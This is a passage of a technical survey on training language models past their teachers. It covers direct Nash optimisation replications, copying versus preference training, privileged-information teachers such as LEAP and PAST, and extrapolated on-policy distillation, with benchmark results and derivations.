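The order matches the theory, but the evidence that the full rule beats the restrictive one is weaker than its 5.8-point lead suggests. On the length-controlled win rate, always preferring the teacher scores 16.2%, the restrictive rule 21.6% and the full rule 22.6%, so the lead shrinks to 1.0 point, too little to be reliable with 805 prompts. The full rule also produced more data, about 214,000 new pairs over the three rounds compared with about 70,000 for the restrictive rule. The amount of data cannot explain the whole order, though, because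 always preferring the teacher yields about 100,000 pairs per round and gave the worst result.

As the learner improved, its answers beat the teacher's more often. Pairs in which the learner's answer won made up 7% of the new training pairs in the first round, 19% in the second and over 64% in the third. The third-round figure overstates how often the learner was better, since an average of 1.9 of its five answers beat the teacher's. The share is higher because a single weak teacher answer can lose to all five of the learner's, and because the learner needs only a one-point lead.

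Another test suggests that the order of training matters. Rosset and colleagues shuffled together the pairs from all three rounds and trained the original model on them in one pass. Its win rate was about 18%, compared with 25.0% for the model trained in rounds. Most of the answers in the pairs came from later versions of the learner, so the original model was training on answers unlike its own.

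The learner also stayed well below its teacher in the larger run, which used about 600,000 prompts over six rounds. Its win rate peaked at 35.0% after the fifth round and ended at 34.4%, or 33.1% with length control. That was a record for a 7-billion-parameter model in 2024, and higher than the score of GPT-4-0613, an older version of GPT-4.

### The independent re-implementation

In November 2026, Tsai and colleagues published what they believe to be the first independent re-implementation. They had run the experiments in 2024, with models that are now out of date. GPT-4o was the teacher and judge, and the learners were Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct. They followed the original procedure, except that pairs of the learner's own answers also needed a two-point gap. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o.

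| Learner | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 45.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 9.9% | 13.6% | 18.4% |

Without length control, the final win rates were 48.3% for Llama (388 wins to 416 losses) and 18.5% for Mistral. Mistral improved about as much as Llama but, like Orca-2.5 in the original experiment, remained far behind the teacher. In all three cases, the gap remaining after three rounds seems to depend heavily on how far below the teacher the learner began.

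The share of pairs that the learner won predicted the final result poorly. The next table counts only the selected pairs with one answer from the learner and one from the teacher.

| Learner and teacher | Learner's share, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final win rate against the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca-2.5, GPT-4-Turbo | 12% | 49% | 82% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o | 9% | 47% | 56% | 48.3% |
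| Mistral 7B, GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 29% | 18.5% |

The share rose in every run, but the learner with the highest share, 82%, won only a quarter of its comparisons on AlpacaEval.

#### What happened when parts were removed

Tsai and colleagues also trained Llama with parts of the procedure removed or changed. These runs used a separate configuration, so they have their own baseline.

| Variant | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate |
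|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% |
| No teacher answers | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| Teacher always preferred | 35.2% | 42.0% |
| Only pairs the teacher wins | 38.0% | 38.6% |
| No earlier pairs | 35.0% | 41.6% |

The variant without earlier pairs started from a different model, one already fine-tuned on UltraFeedback answers. Compared with a full run from that model, it scored 9.9 points lower with length control and 3.5 points lower without it.

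With length control, every change lowered the win rate considerably, and the three labelling rules ranked in the same order as in 2024. The plain win rates hardly support this. Always preferring the teacher did as well as the full rule, and removing the teacher's answers lowered the win rate by less than one point. The full procedure also produced the longest answers, so its advantage depends on whether the length adjustment works for such long texts. The same procedure had won 48.3% in the main run, 6.5 points more than in this configuration, a gap larger than any difference between plain win rates in the table.

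More samples from the learner brought no clear benefit. With one learner answer per prompt instead of five, the number of selected pairs fell from about 68,500 to 6,700, yet the length-controlled win rate was 44.9%. Every pair in the smaller set matched a learner answer with a teacher answer. Since removing the teacher's answers lowered the win rate by seven points, comparisons with the teacher may account for much of the benefit. Varying the minimum margin from one point to five changed the result by at most 2.4 points.

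#### Open-weight judges and missing controls

The learners also improved without a proprietary judge, though by less. With Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as judge, the smaller Llama model made 62% of the length-controlled gain it had made with GPT-4o. With Mistral Large 2 as judge, Mistral reached 16.3% and made 82% of its earlier gain, but it did not improve after the first round. Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the teacher's answers in these runs, so the results apply only to the scoring.

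They trained each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. Changing the learning rate alone shifted some win rates by 5 to 10 points, and they may have chosen the rate using the same benchmark they report. GPT-4o was both the teacher and the final judge, which adds to the uncertainty.

Two missing controls matter most for judging the teacher's role. The study did not train the original learner offline on the first round's pairs for the same number of updates, which would show whether later rounds add anything. It also did not fine-tune the learner directly on GPT-4o's answers. It did include a copying baseline, which reached 33.7% with Llama, but that baseline copied answers from UltraFeedback's pool of older models, many of them probably weaker than the learner. The experiments therefore cannot show whether copying GPT-4o would have worked just as well.

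### The objection that copying would do as well

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) had already raised this possibility in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. At the time, developers often fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then improved it with preferences from GPT-4. The gains from the second step looked impressive, but that step was also the first to use the stronger model, so they might only have made up for GPT-3.5's weaker answers in the first step.

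The test used prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, to train several base models in two ways. In the first, the model copied answers to all the prompts. In the second, it copied answers to 10% of them and then trained with DPO on the remaining 90%, where each pair had one answer from the teacher and one from the learner. GPT-4 or Claude judged both the DPO pairs and the final evaluation on AlpacaEval, and this overlap should have favoured preference training.

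When models copied answers written by GPT-3.5, adding feedback from the stronger model usually raised their win rate by more than ten points. But for every base model tested, copying the stronger model's answers without feedback worked as well or better. When the stronger model both wrote the answers and judged the pairs, feedback added little or nothing.

In the running example with $\beta=2$, one exact round of preference training gives the original learner a 46.8% win rate against the teacher, below the 50% that a perfect copy of the teacher would get. Starting from the perfect copy, the same training gives 53.2%. So copying the teacher can work better than preference training when the learner starts well below the teacher, and preference training after copying may add only a few points in one round.

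Sharma and colleagues offer a similar explanation, based on a simulation with 100 possible responses in which the teacher's responses ranked around the 80th percentile and the learner's around the 40th. Copying the teacher earned a higher average reward than preference training on pairs of the learner's own responses, because those pairs contained hardly any good ones. Poor coverage of good responses cannot fully explain their experiments, though, because every pair in them included a teacher answer. They also found that the base model mattered more than whose answers it trained on. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of comparisons after training on preferences between answers from its own fine-tuned version, and 68.5% with answers from the weaker Llama 7B.

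The objection has limits because these experiments used a single round of offline preference training, without fresh answers from an improving learner. The learners were compared with text-davinci-003, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3, so the results do not show whether any of them came close to GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues describe their claim as limited, and expect feedback to be useful when the pairs contain good enough responses and the judge is accurate.

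### Replies and newer tests

The original DNO experiments partly address this. Rosset and colleagues also fine-tuned Orca-2.5 on GPT-4-Turbo's answers to the UltraFeedback prompts. Four passes raised its win rate only from 7.0% to 8.0%, while DNO reached 25.0% with GPT-4-Turbo as teacher and judge. Copying the stronger model was not enough for this learner. But Orca-2.5 had already been extensively fine-tuned, so it may have had less to gain from further copying than the base models in Sharma and colleagues' experiments.

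The re-implementation supports the objection's point about initial data quality. When Tsai and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on UltraFeedback's older answers before applying DNO, the final length-controlled win rate was 12.6%, compared with 18.4% without that fine-tuning. For Llama, the two win rates were almost equal.

Later studies tested whether preference training can teach something that copying cannot. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on pairs in which even the preferred answer came from a weaker model. Copying the preferred answers lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. The improvement over the original model is small, but it cannot come from imitating better answers. Geng and colleagues hypothesise that the difference in quality within a pair gives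 the learner a direction in which to improve, even if both answers are below its own level.

A second experiment used the learner's own answers as the preferred ones and answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the rejected ones. DPO raised the average from 63.9 to 64.3, while copying lowered it to 62.7. DPO with the labels reversed lowered the average to 63.2, so the gain depended on which answer was preferred, not on DPO training alone.

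Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe. The original preference data contained answers from models with around 70 billion parameters, scored by GPT-4o at a cost of about $10,000. They replaced these with pairs of answers from two smaller models, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and always labelled the larger model's answer as preferred. The model trained on these pairs, without a judge, matched the original on 11 benchmarks. Those gains therefore didn't require a strong teacher, though this leaves open whether copying one would have done better.

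*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, compares two ways of using answers from Qwen3 32B to train a learner that had already trained on a large set of worked solutions. Further fine-tuning on these answers lowered the learner's scores on every evaluation, while DPO that preferred them to answers from Qwen3 0.6B brought strong gains in mathematics and programming. The developers suspect that Qwen3 32B's answers were worse than the data the learner had already seen. If so, the learner could no longer improve by imitating those answers, but it could still improve by learning to prefer them to much weaker ones.

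This does not work for every learner. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested a very similar pairing, Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B, on much smaller models. The average score rose by only 0.7 points for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and 0.2 for Qwen2 1.5B. An existing preference dataset raised the Qwen2 model's average by 3.2 points, so this learner could benefit from DPO, but a large difference in quality between the two answers was evidently not enough.

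*Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) gives the most direct comparison of copying and preference training. In its experiments, several small learners trained on the same correct solutions from a teacher, either by copying them or by using DPO to prefer them to incorrect ones. On mathematics problems, most learners did at least as well with DPO as with copying. The main exception was Gemma 2 2B, which gave the teacher's correct solutions a very low probability before training and barely improved with DPO.

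Copying some of the solutions before DPO raised that probability and made DPO effective for the learners that had struggled. This fits both the results of Sharma and colleagues and the later ones. Copying is most useful while the teacher's good answers are still unlikely under the learner's policy, and preference training becomes more useful once the learner can produce answers of similar quality.

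## Teachers that see what the learner cannot

In the previous section's experiments, the teacher was usually a more capable model than the learner. Developers can also improve a teacher by giving it more information, such as the task hints that RetireOPD's teacher received. Such privileged information is anything the teacher can use in training but the learner will not have at test time. Examples include the location of each object in a household game, the product that fits a shopper's request, and the correct command or the unit tests in a programming task. The idea is older than language models. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) cites a driving agent that saw the true state of the road scene and taught another agent that saw only camera images.

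Facts the learner cannot see can make even a weak model a useful teacher, especially when the learner has already made a mistake. If the learner has put the wrong object in the microwave, the teacher has to work out what happened and undo it, which is often harder than doing the task from the start. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model continued failed attempts at reasoning problems. It recovered 77% of the time with the correct solution in its prompt, compared with 37% with no solution and 32% with an unrelated one.

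### What a copy of an informed teacher learns

The learner cannot act on facts it does not have. Suppose a phone is in the desk in 70% of games and in the drawer in the other 30%, and the player may open only one of them. A teacher that knows the location always opens the right one. Every game looks the same to the learner, so if it perfectly matches how often the teacher opens each one, it opens the desk 70% of the time and finds the phone in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of games. At temperature zero it would always open the desk and succeed in 70%. Both figures are well below the informed teacher's 100%, but above the 50% of a teacher that doesn't know the location and guesses evenly. The learner does better than that because it learns from the informed teacher's choices how often the phone is in the desk.

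Suppose the player can also ring the phone first, and that this leads to success in 90% of games. Ringing is the learner's best option, but the informed teacher never rings because it already knows the location. A learner that copies this teacher therefore never learns to look for information.

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, express the limit as an identity. Let $\mu^+(\cdot\mid s,z)$ be the informed teacher's policy in situation $s$ with hidden facts $z$, and $\bar\mu(\cdot\mid s)$ its average over the hidden facts that are possible in that situation. Then

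$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu^+(\cdot\mid s,z)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\mu(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)) + I(a;z\mid s).$$

The last term, the mutual information, measures how much the teacher's action depends on the hidden facts. Training the learner cannot reduce it. In the phone example it is 0.61, and the learner's best copy of the teacher is the 70:30 average.

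Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, prove that even a perfect informed teacher may teach nothing. In one task where this happens, the learner writes $T$ symbols, each 0 or 1, and succeeds if they are all the same. A learner that chooses at random succeeds with probability $2^{1-T}$, about 0.2% for ten symbols. The teacher sees the learner's whole attempt and, at every position, gives the last symbol of that attempt, so it always succeeds. But the last symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever came before it, so on average the teacher chooses 0 and 1 equally often, as the learner already does.

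### The LEAP algorithm

Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better Than Your Teacher*, tried to use hidden facts without giving the learner advice it cannot follow. Their method, LEAP (learning from experts with access to privilege), extends DAgger to language-model agents:

1. The learner trains on demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning.
2. It attempts the training tasks, writing a reason and an action at each step.
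3. On the tasks it failed, the teacher reads the history, the learner's reason and action, and the hidden facts. It then writes a better reason and action.
4. The learner trains on these corrections and returns to step 2.
5. After the last round, the program keeps the learner that did best on validation tasks.

The teacher's prompt instructs it to use the hidden facts without revealing them. If the phone is in the desk, the teacher may write that people often leave phones on desks, so checking the desk is quicker than opening every drawer.

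Step 4 has two versions. In the default supervised version, the learner copies the corrections from all rounds so far. The preference version uses DPO as SPIN does, always preferring the teacher's correction to the learner's own reason and action, but here the teacher has seen both the learner's mistake and the hidden facts.

### What the theorem guarantees

After $N$ rounds on tasks of $H$ steps, at least one of the learners satisfies

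$$\frac{J(\pi)}{H} \;\ge\; \frac{J(\mu^+)}{H} - u\,(\epsilon+\gamma_N).$$

- $J(\mu^+)/H$ is the informed teacher's average reward per step.
- The recoverability coefficient $u$ plays the same role as in DAgger's bound. It is the largest advantage, positive or negative, that any single action can have if the informed teacher finishes the task.
- The realizability gap $\epsilon$ is the average distance between the informed teacher's choices and those of the best policy available to the learner, which sees only the history. The distance adds up the absolute differences in probability, so it lies between 0 and 2. The theorem takes the average in whichever policy's situations make it largest.
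- The regret $\gamma_N$ is how much worse the learners imitated the teacher, on average over the rounds, than that best policy would have. As before, it shrinks towards zero over the rounds.

The proof applies the performance difference lemma and uses $u$ to limit each advantage in the sum.

In the phone example without ringing, $u$ is 1. The policy closest to the teacher always opens the desk. Its distance from the teacher is 0 in 70% of games and 2 in the rest, so $\epsilon = 0.6$. With no regret, the theorem guarantees a success rate of 40%, although this policy reaches 70%. A policy that rings the phone succeeds most often, but its distance from the teacher is the maximum of 2 in every game.

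The theorem bounds how far the learner's total reward can fall below the *informed* teacher's, but does not prove that the learner surpasses that teacher. It guarantees that the learner surpasses the same teacher *without* the hidden facts only if those facts raise the teacher's total reward by more than $Hu(\epsilon+\gamma_N)$. In the phone example, the learner does surpass the uninformed teacher, but the theorem does not guarantee this because the hidden facts raise the teacher's total reward by 0.5, less than the required 0.6.

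Choudhury and Sodhi also analyse a constrained teacher. It stays as close as possible to the informed teacher while remaining within a KL divergence of $\delta$ from the uninformed teacher $\mu$. This limits the realizability gap to $\sqrt{2\delta}$, provided that the learner's model class contains $\mu$. The constrained teacher is a geometric mixture,

$$\mu_\delta \;\propto\; (\mu^+)^{1/(1+\lambda)}\,\mu^{\lambda/(1+\lambda)},$$

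where a larger $\lambda$ corresponds to a smaller $\delta$. (The published formula leaves out the division by $1+\lambda$.) At $\delta = 0$ the hidden facts have no effect, and the guarantee is only that the learner roughly matches the uninformed teacher. A moderate $\delta$ may do better, but the assumption about the model class is doubtful when GPT-4o teaches an 8-billion-parameter model. The experiments only approximated the constrained teacher through the prompt, because GPT-4o's full probabilities were not available.

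### Results on three kinds of task

GPT-4o was the teacher throughout. The last column gives its own result without the hidden facts, when prompted to reason before each action.

| Task | Learner | After demonstrations | Best LEAP round | GPT-4o, uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar games | Llama 3 8B | 65.7% | 91.8% | 65.7% |
| WebShop, score out of 100 | Llama 3 8B | 29.4 | 61.8 | 58.4 |
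| InterCode Bash | Llama 3.1 8B | 41.4% | 49.9% | 71.3% |
| InterCode Bash | Llama 3.1 70B | 60.3% | 71.8% | 71.3% |

On ALFWorld, the learner surpassed uninformed GPT-4o, with a win rate of about 63% when equal outcomes count as half a win for each. Most of the gain came in the first round, after which the learner succeeded in 91.0% of games. Its success rate fell to 83.6% in the second round and recovered to 91.8% in the third. The final learner needed 11.3 actions per game on average, compared with GPT-4o's 20.2. Choudhury and Sodhi attribute this to better searching, because GPT-4o looks where internet text suggests objects will be, whereas the corrections reflect where ALFWorld puts them. This is the same benefit as learning that 70% of phones are in desks. The comparison favours the learner, though, because the learner trained on the game and GPT-4o did not.

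The margin on WebShop, an online shopping task, was only 3.4 points. On InterCode, where the agent operates a computer through typed commands, the 70B learner performed about as well as GPT-4o, and the 8B learner performed far worse. Choudhury and Sodhi conclude that a teacher may be hard to surpass if it is already strong without hidden facts.

#### How much the teacher should reveal

On ALFWorld, they also wrote five prompts, each telling the teacher to use more of the hidden information than the last, and trained a learner for one round with each. The learner started at 65.7%. It reached 73.1% with the most cautious teacher, which used almost none of the hidden information and gave realistic but mostly useless corrections. It reached 91% with the middle prompt, but collapsed to 5.2% with the most open teacher. That teacher chose correct actions but gave the object's location as the reason,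 so the learner learned to rely on facts it would not have.

In robotics, the best-performing informed policy is not always the best one to copy. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and Singh, 2025) found that adding noise to the teacher's movements during the teacher's training could improve the learner in simulated movement tasks.

#### Self-improvement and the choice of update

LEAP also worked on ALFWorld when Llama 3 8B was its own teacher. With the hidden facts in the teacher's prompt, the learner's score rose from 65.7% to 82.1% and then to 91.8%, as high as with GPT-4o as the teacher. In this game, the hidden facts seem to matter more than the teacher's general ability.

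Supervised training worked better than preference optimisation. After one round on familiar ALFWorld games, it raised success from 68.6% to 96.4%, compared with 87.1% for KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which uses answers marked good or bad instead of pairs) and 74.3% for DPO. The order was the same on unfamiliar games, at 91.0%, 88.1% and 71.6%. KTO's good result is weak evidence for preference training, because its settings gave rejected answers no weight, which made it behave much like supervised training. DPO's learning rate was 60 times smaller than that of supervised training, but this alone cannot explain DPO's result, because KTO used the same small rate. These figures fit the finding that copying works better while good answers are still unlikely under the learner's policy.

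### Training a model against a better-informed copy of itself

Several groups developed this kind of self-teaching further in 2026. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced a form of on-policy self-distillation for mathematics. As in ordinary on-policy distillation, the teacher supplies next-word probabilities for the learner's own attempt, but here the teacher is a frozen copy of the original model with the correct solution in its prompt. The method also limits how much any single word can contribute to the loss.

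Self-distillation raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on three competitions from 37.1% to 42.5% in 100 steps, while reinforcement learning on correct answers reached 37.7% at its best checkpoint. The 8B model improved only from 61.8% to 63.4%, slightly below the 64.0% it reached with reinforcement learning. Self-distillation used much less compute because it generated one short attempt per problem instead of eight long ones.

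Yang and colleagues found that this kind of training can also leak information from the teacher to the learner. One of their models wrote that its calculation disagreed with "the reference solution", although it had not been given one. Such references became more frequent during training, while accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then fell. They argue that each update pulls the learner towards one particular solution, and that these pulls do not fully cancel in practice. In their alternative, the correctness of the answer determines whether a word becomes more or less likely, and the informed copy affects only the size of that change.

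Self-distillation can also harm models that reason at length before answering. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five such models, and the average score of every one fell. Their experiment with Qwen3-1.7B separates the effect of the hidden solution from that of the teacher:

| Teacher | Solution in the teacher's prompt | Learner's average score |
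|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 35.0% |
| Copy of the learner | Yes | 30.8% |

Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the full solution. Kaur and colleagues found that the larger teacher normally favoured words such as "wait" where the learner was correcting itself, but discouraged them when given the solution. This may be because a model that already has the answer has little need to check its work, but the mechanism is not settled. When Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) relaxed the training pressure on such words in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, the learner used them about as often as before.

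### Whether the hidden solution causes the gains

Zhang and colleagues compared six versions of the hidden information, from the bare answer to a full reasoning trace, with a control teacher that had none. On their own test problems, Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points when the teacher saw no solution, 1.7 when it saw the answer to a different problem and 3.1 when it saw a polished solution. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over the control was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons. The benefit was larger for SmolLM3-3B, which scored 2.0 points above the control halfway through training when its teacher saw a full trace.

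A teacher that hasn't seen the solution can still improve the learner because the two run in different modes. Qwen3 models have a "thinking" setting in which they reason at length before answering. Zhao and colleagues switched it on for the teacher and off for the learner. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-8B to test separately the effects of the thinking setting and of showing the teacher the solution. The scores are averages over three competitions with the learner's thinking off.

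| Solution given to the teacher | Teacher's thinking on | Teacher's thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| None | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| Solution to another problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |

The learner started at 19.3%, while the original model already scored 63.1% with thinking on. Almost the whole gain therefore came from the teacher's thinking mode, and training mainly transferred an existing ability to the non-thinking mode.

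He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, trained learners to move *away* from the copy that was given a solution, with thinking off for both. Qwen3-8B's score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from about 26% to 73%, and to 71.5% even when the copy was given solutions to unrelated problems. Its answers also became far longer. The copy with a solution tends to give short answers, so moving away from it encourages more reasoning. Again the ability was not new, since Adhinarta and colleagues measured 75.6% on the same competition for the original model with thinking on.

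The same explanation does not fit LEAP's results. Its most cautious teacher was close to a control without hidden facts, and the learner did 18 points worse with that teacher than with the middle prompt. One plausible reason the two cases differ is that object locations in ALFWorld follow patterns the learner could not have known in advance, whereas a mathematical solution follows from the problem.

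#### Training the teacher to give usable advice

Feng and colleagues derive a condition under which informed advice does help. For a small step towards the teacher's average policy to improve the learner, the sum

$$\sum_a \big(\bar\mu(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

has to be positive on average over the situations the learner reaches. The value $Q^\pi$ assumes that the learner finishes the task, so an opening that only the informed teacher could complete earns no credit. In the task with matching symbols the sum is zero.

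Their method, PAST, trains the teacher as well as the learner. The teacher sees the solution and the learner's complete attempt. On failed attempts it learns to reach the correct answer while staying close to the learner's policy, and on correct ones it learns to reproduce the learner's probabilities. PAST raised Qwen3-1.7B's average over three competitions from 38.6% to 48.4%, while ordinary self-distillation raised it to 42.8%. Feng and colleagues obtained this smaller gain with thinking on. It conflicts with the losses that Kaur and colleagues reported for the same model, so the harm must depend on details of the training.

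Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, used a similar penalty to train agents that call software tools. One network served as both teacher and learner. The teacher was rewarded for completing the task and penalised for its KL divergence from the learner. Unlike the learner, the teacher saw a stronger model's successful actions, though not its reasoning. The method consistently outperformed supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even when that baseline had access to the stronger model's reasoning.

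## Going past the teacher by extrapolation

The difference between a teacher and a weaker policy, such as the model the teacher started from, shows how the teacher improved. Extrapolation trains the learner to move further in the same direction than the teacher did. It requires neither a judge nor any answer better than the teacher's, but it assumes that moving in this direction still improves the policy beyond the point the teacher reached.

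### The formula

On-policy distillation minimises the KL divergence from learner to teacher, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$, on text that the learner writes. Adding and subtracting the log-probability of a third policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, gives

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\mu(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

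The right-hand side is the KL-penalised objective with $\beta=1$ and the log-ratio of teacher to reference as the score. In other words, the log-ratio serves as an implicit reward. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, multiply it by a factor $\lambda$, which changes the solution to

$$\pi_\lambda \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\left(\frac{\mu}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{\lambda} = \mu\left(\frac{\mu}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{\lambda-1}.$$

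A factor of 0 returns the reference policy, and a factor of 1 returns the teacher. A factor above 1 moves the learner past the teacher, exaggerating every difference between the teacher and the reference policy.

The implicit reward matches the true score exactly only when the teacher solves the KL-penalised objective with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ as its starting point. The log-ratio is then the true score divided by $\beta$, plus a constant for each prompt. Extrapolating by $\lambda$ therefore gives the policy the same training would produce with a penalty $\lambda$ times smaller.

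The running example takes the original learner as the reference.

| Factor | a | b | c | Win rate against the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (learner) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 41.1% |
| 1 (teacher) | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.100 | 50.0% |
| 1.25 | 0.136 | 0.774 | 0.090 | 51.2% |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.907 | 0.056 | 52.7% |
| 2.5 | 0.015 | 0.947 | 0.038 | 52.8% |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 52.3% |

The learner surpasses its teacher, but no extrapolation factor makes c the most likely response. The teacher gives c exactly as often as the learner does, so the log-ratio for c is zero, and b is the only response the teacher gives more often. The learner improves only by giving a less often. Beyond a factor of about 2.5, the harm from giving c less often outweighs that gain.

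With a different reference, extrapolating from the same teacher can favour c. Suppose the teacher came from a reference policy with probabilities 0.425, 0.547 and 0.029, through an exact KL-penalised update with $\beta=1$. That update raised the probability of c more than threefold, although the teacher still rarely gives it. An extrapolation factor of 2 then gives a win rate of 56.3%, and any factor above about 2.95 makes c the most likely response.

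### Generalized On-Policy Distillation

Yang, Liu and colleagues call their framework Generalized On-Policy Distillation and use the name ExOPD for the version with a factor above 1. They used reinforcement learning to train two teachers from Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode off, one for mathematics and one for programming. They then distilled each teacher back into the original model. That model was also the reference, so the log-ratio measured exactly what reinforcement learning had changed.

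With an extrapolation factor of 1.25, the learner averaged 48.0% on four mathematics competitions, compared with 46.0% for its teacher and 46.5% for plain distillation. In programming, it scored 62.1%, compared with 61.2% for its teacher and 60.8% for plain distillation. The two-point lead in mathematics corresponds to a 51% win rate over the teacher, counting ties as half a win. A single learner trained on both teachers also outscored each teacher in that teacher's field.

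A factor of 1.5 made training unstable and lowered the scores. Yang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the learner was exploiting words whose very large log-ratios had little to do with quality. Answers also became longer as the factor grew, which may explain part of the decline. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, ran a similar experiment with the released settings. Larger factors lowered accuracy when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), as in the original evaluation, but raised it when the limit was 32,000.

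ExOPD might have surpassed the teachers only because they had stopped training too early. To check this, Yang, Liu and colleagues gave the mathematics teacher another 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which raised its score only to 46.9%, while ExOPD had reached 48.0% in 50 steps. Against teachers trained for 1,200 steps, however, ExOPD led by only 0.3 points in mathematics and 1.2 points in programming. The researchers had also trained the teachers without a KL penalty, so the argument that the log-ratio is a scaled version of the true score holds only loosely.

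ExPO, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, extrapolates without further training. It subtracts the starting model's weights from the trained model's weights, then adds a fraction of the difference to the trained model. In tests by Yang, Liu and colleagues, ExPO scored 45.8% in mathematics and 61.0% in programming, slightly below the teachers. When they averaged the two teachers' weights first, ExPO scored 62.6% in programming, more than ExOPD's 62.0% with both teachers, but only 45.0% in mathematics.

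With a much larger teacher, the learner improved but stayed well below it. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher scored 59.7%, while the 4-billion-parameter learner scored 42.6% after plain distillation and 45.3% after ExOPD. The teacher's starting point was not available, so the learner's starting point served as the reference. As a result, the log-ratio also included differences between the two models unrelated to the teacher's later training. In a separate test where the teacher's starting point was available, using it as the reference improved the results.

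### Later comparisons

Two papers from November 2026 include ExOPD as a baseline and measure average accuracy on mathematics problems. Fang, Wang and Pei (2026), in *D²-OPD*, trained learners that had only been pretrained, while Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, used learners that had already been post-trained.

| Source | Teacher and its score | Learner | Plain distillation | ExOPD | The paper's own method |
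|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang, Wang and Pei | Qwen3-8B, 77.8 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.6 | 32.1 | 47.2 |
| | Qwen3-4B, 34.7 | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 14.2 | 20.0 | 22.3 |
| | Qwen3-30B, 78.4 | Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.9 | 33.8 | 46.3 |
| Fang, Zhong and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, 62.0 | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.9 | 47.1 | 52.6 |
| | Qwen3-30B, 73.8 | Qwen3-1.7B | 43.2 | 45.0 | 53.1 |
| | MiMo-7B, 70.2 | Qwen3-1.7B | 50.6 | 44.4 | 59.3 |
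| | Qwen3-30B, 73.8 | Qwen3-4B | 62.8 | 67.1 | 70.6 |
| | Qwen3-30B, 73.8 | Qwen3-8B | 65.7 | 67.0 | 76.1 |

ExOPD beat plain distillation in six of the eight settings but never surpassed a teacher. It beat a teacher's average only in the original experiments, where the teacher had been made by applying reinforcement learning to the learner's starting model. In one of the two settings where it failed to beat plain distillation, the teacher came from a different model family, MiMo. In the other, the learner's starting model had to serve as the reference, but this cannot fully explain the failure because ExOPD had worked with such a reference in the original experiments.

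Fang, Wang and Pei trace part of the problem to the fixed factor. Suppose the teacher gives some word a probability of 0.001 and the reference gives it $10^{-7}$, while their probabilities for every other word are roughly equal. The word's probability under the extrapolated target is then about 9% with a factor of 1.5 and 91% with a factor of 2. A small error in the reference's probability for the word can therefore greatly change the target.

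Their method, D²-OPD, instead limits the KL divergence from the target to the teacher at every word. If the limit is $\epsilon$, a set of words to which the teacher gives a total probability $\rho$ can receive at most

$$\frac{\epsilon+\log 2}{\log(1/\rho)}.$$

With $\epsilon=1$, the word in the example could receive no more than about 25%. In the first setting, removing the limit lowered the score from 47.2 to 43.3, and removing extrapolation altogether lowered it to 34.2. This suggests that extrapolation helps even a learner far below its teacher, provided the target stays close enough to the teacher. *REOPD* (2026) similarly keeps the ordinary pull towards the teacher everywhere, but varies how far each word's target goes beyond the teacher.

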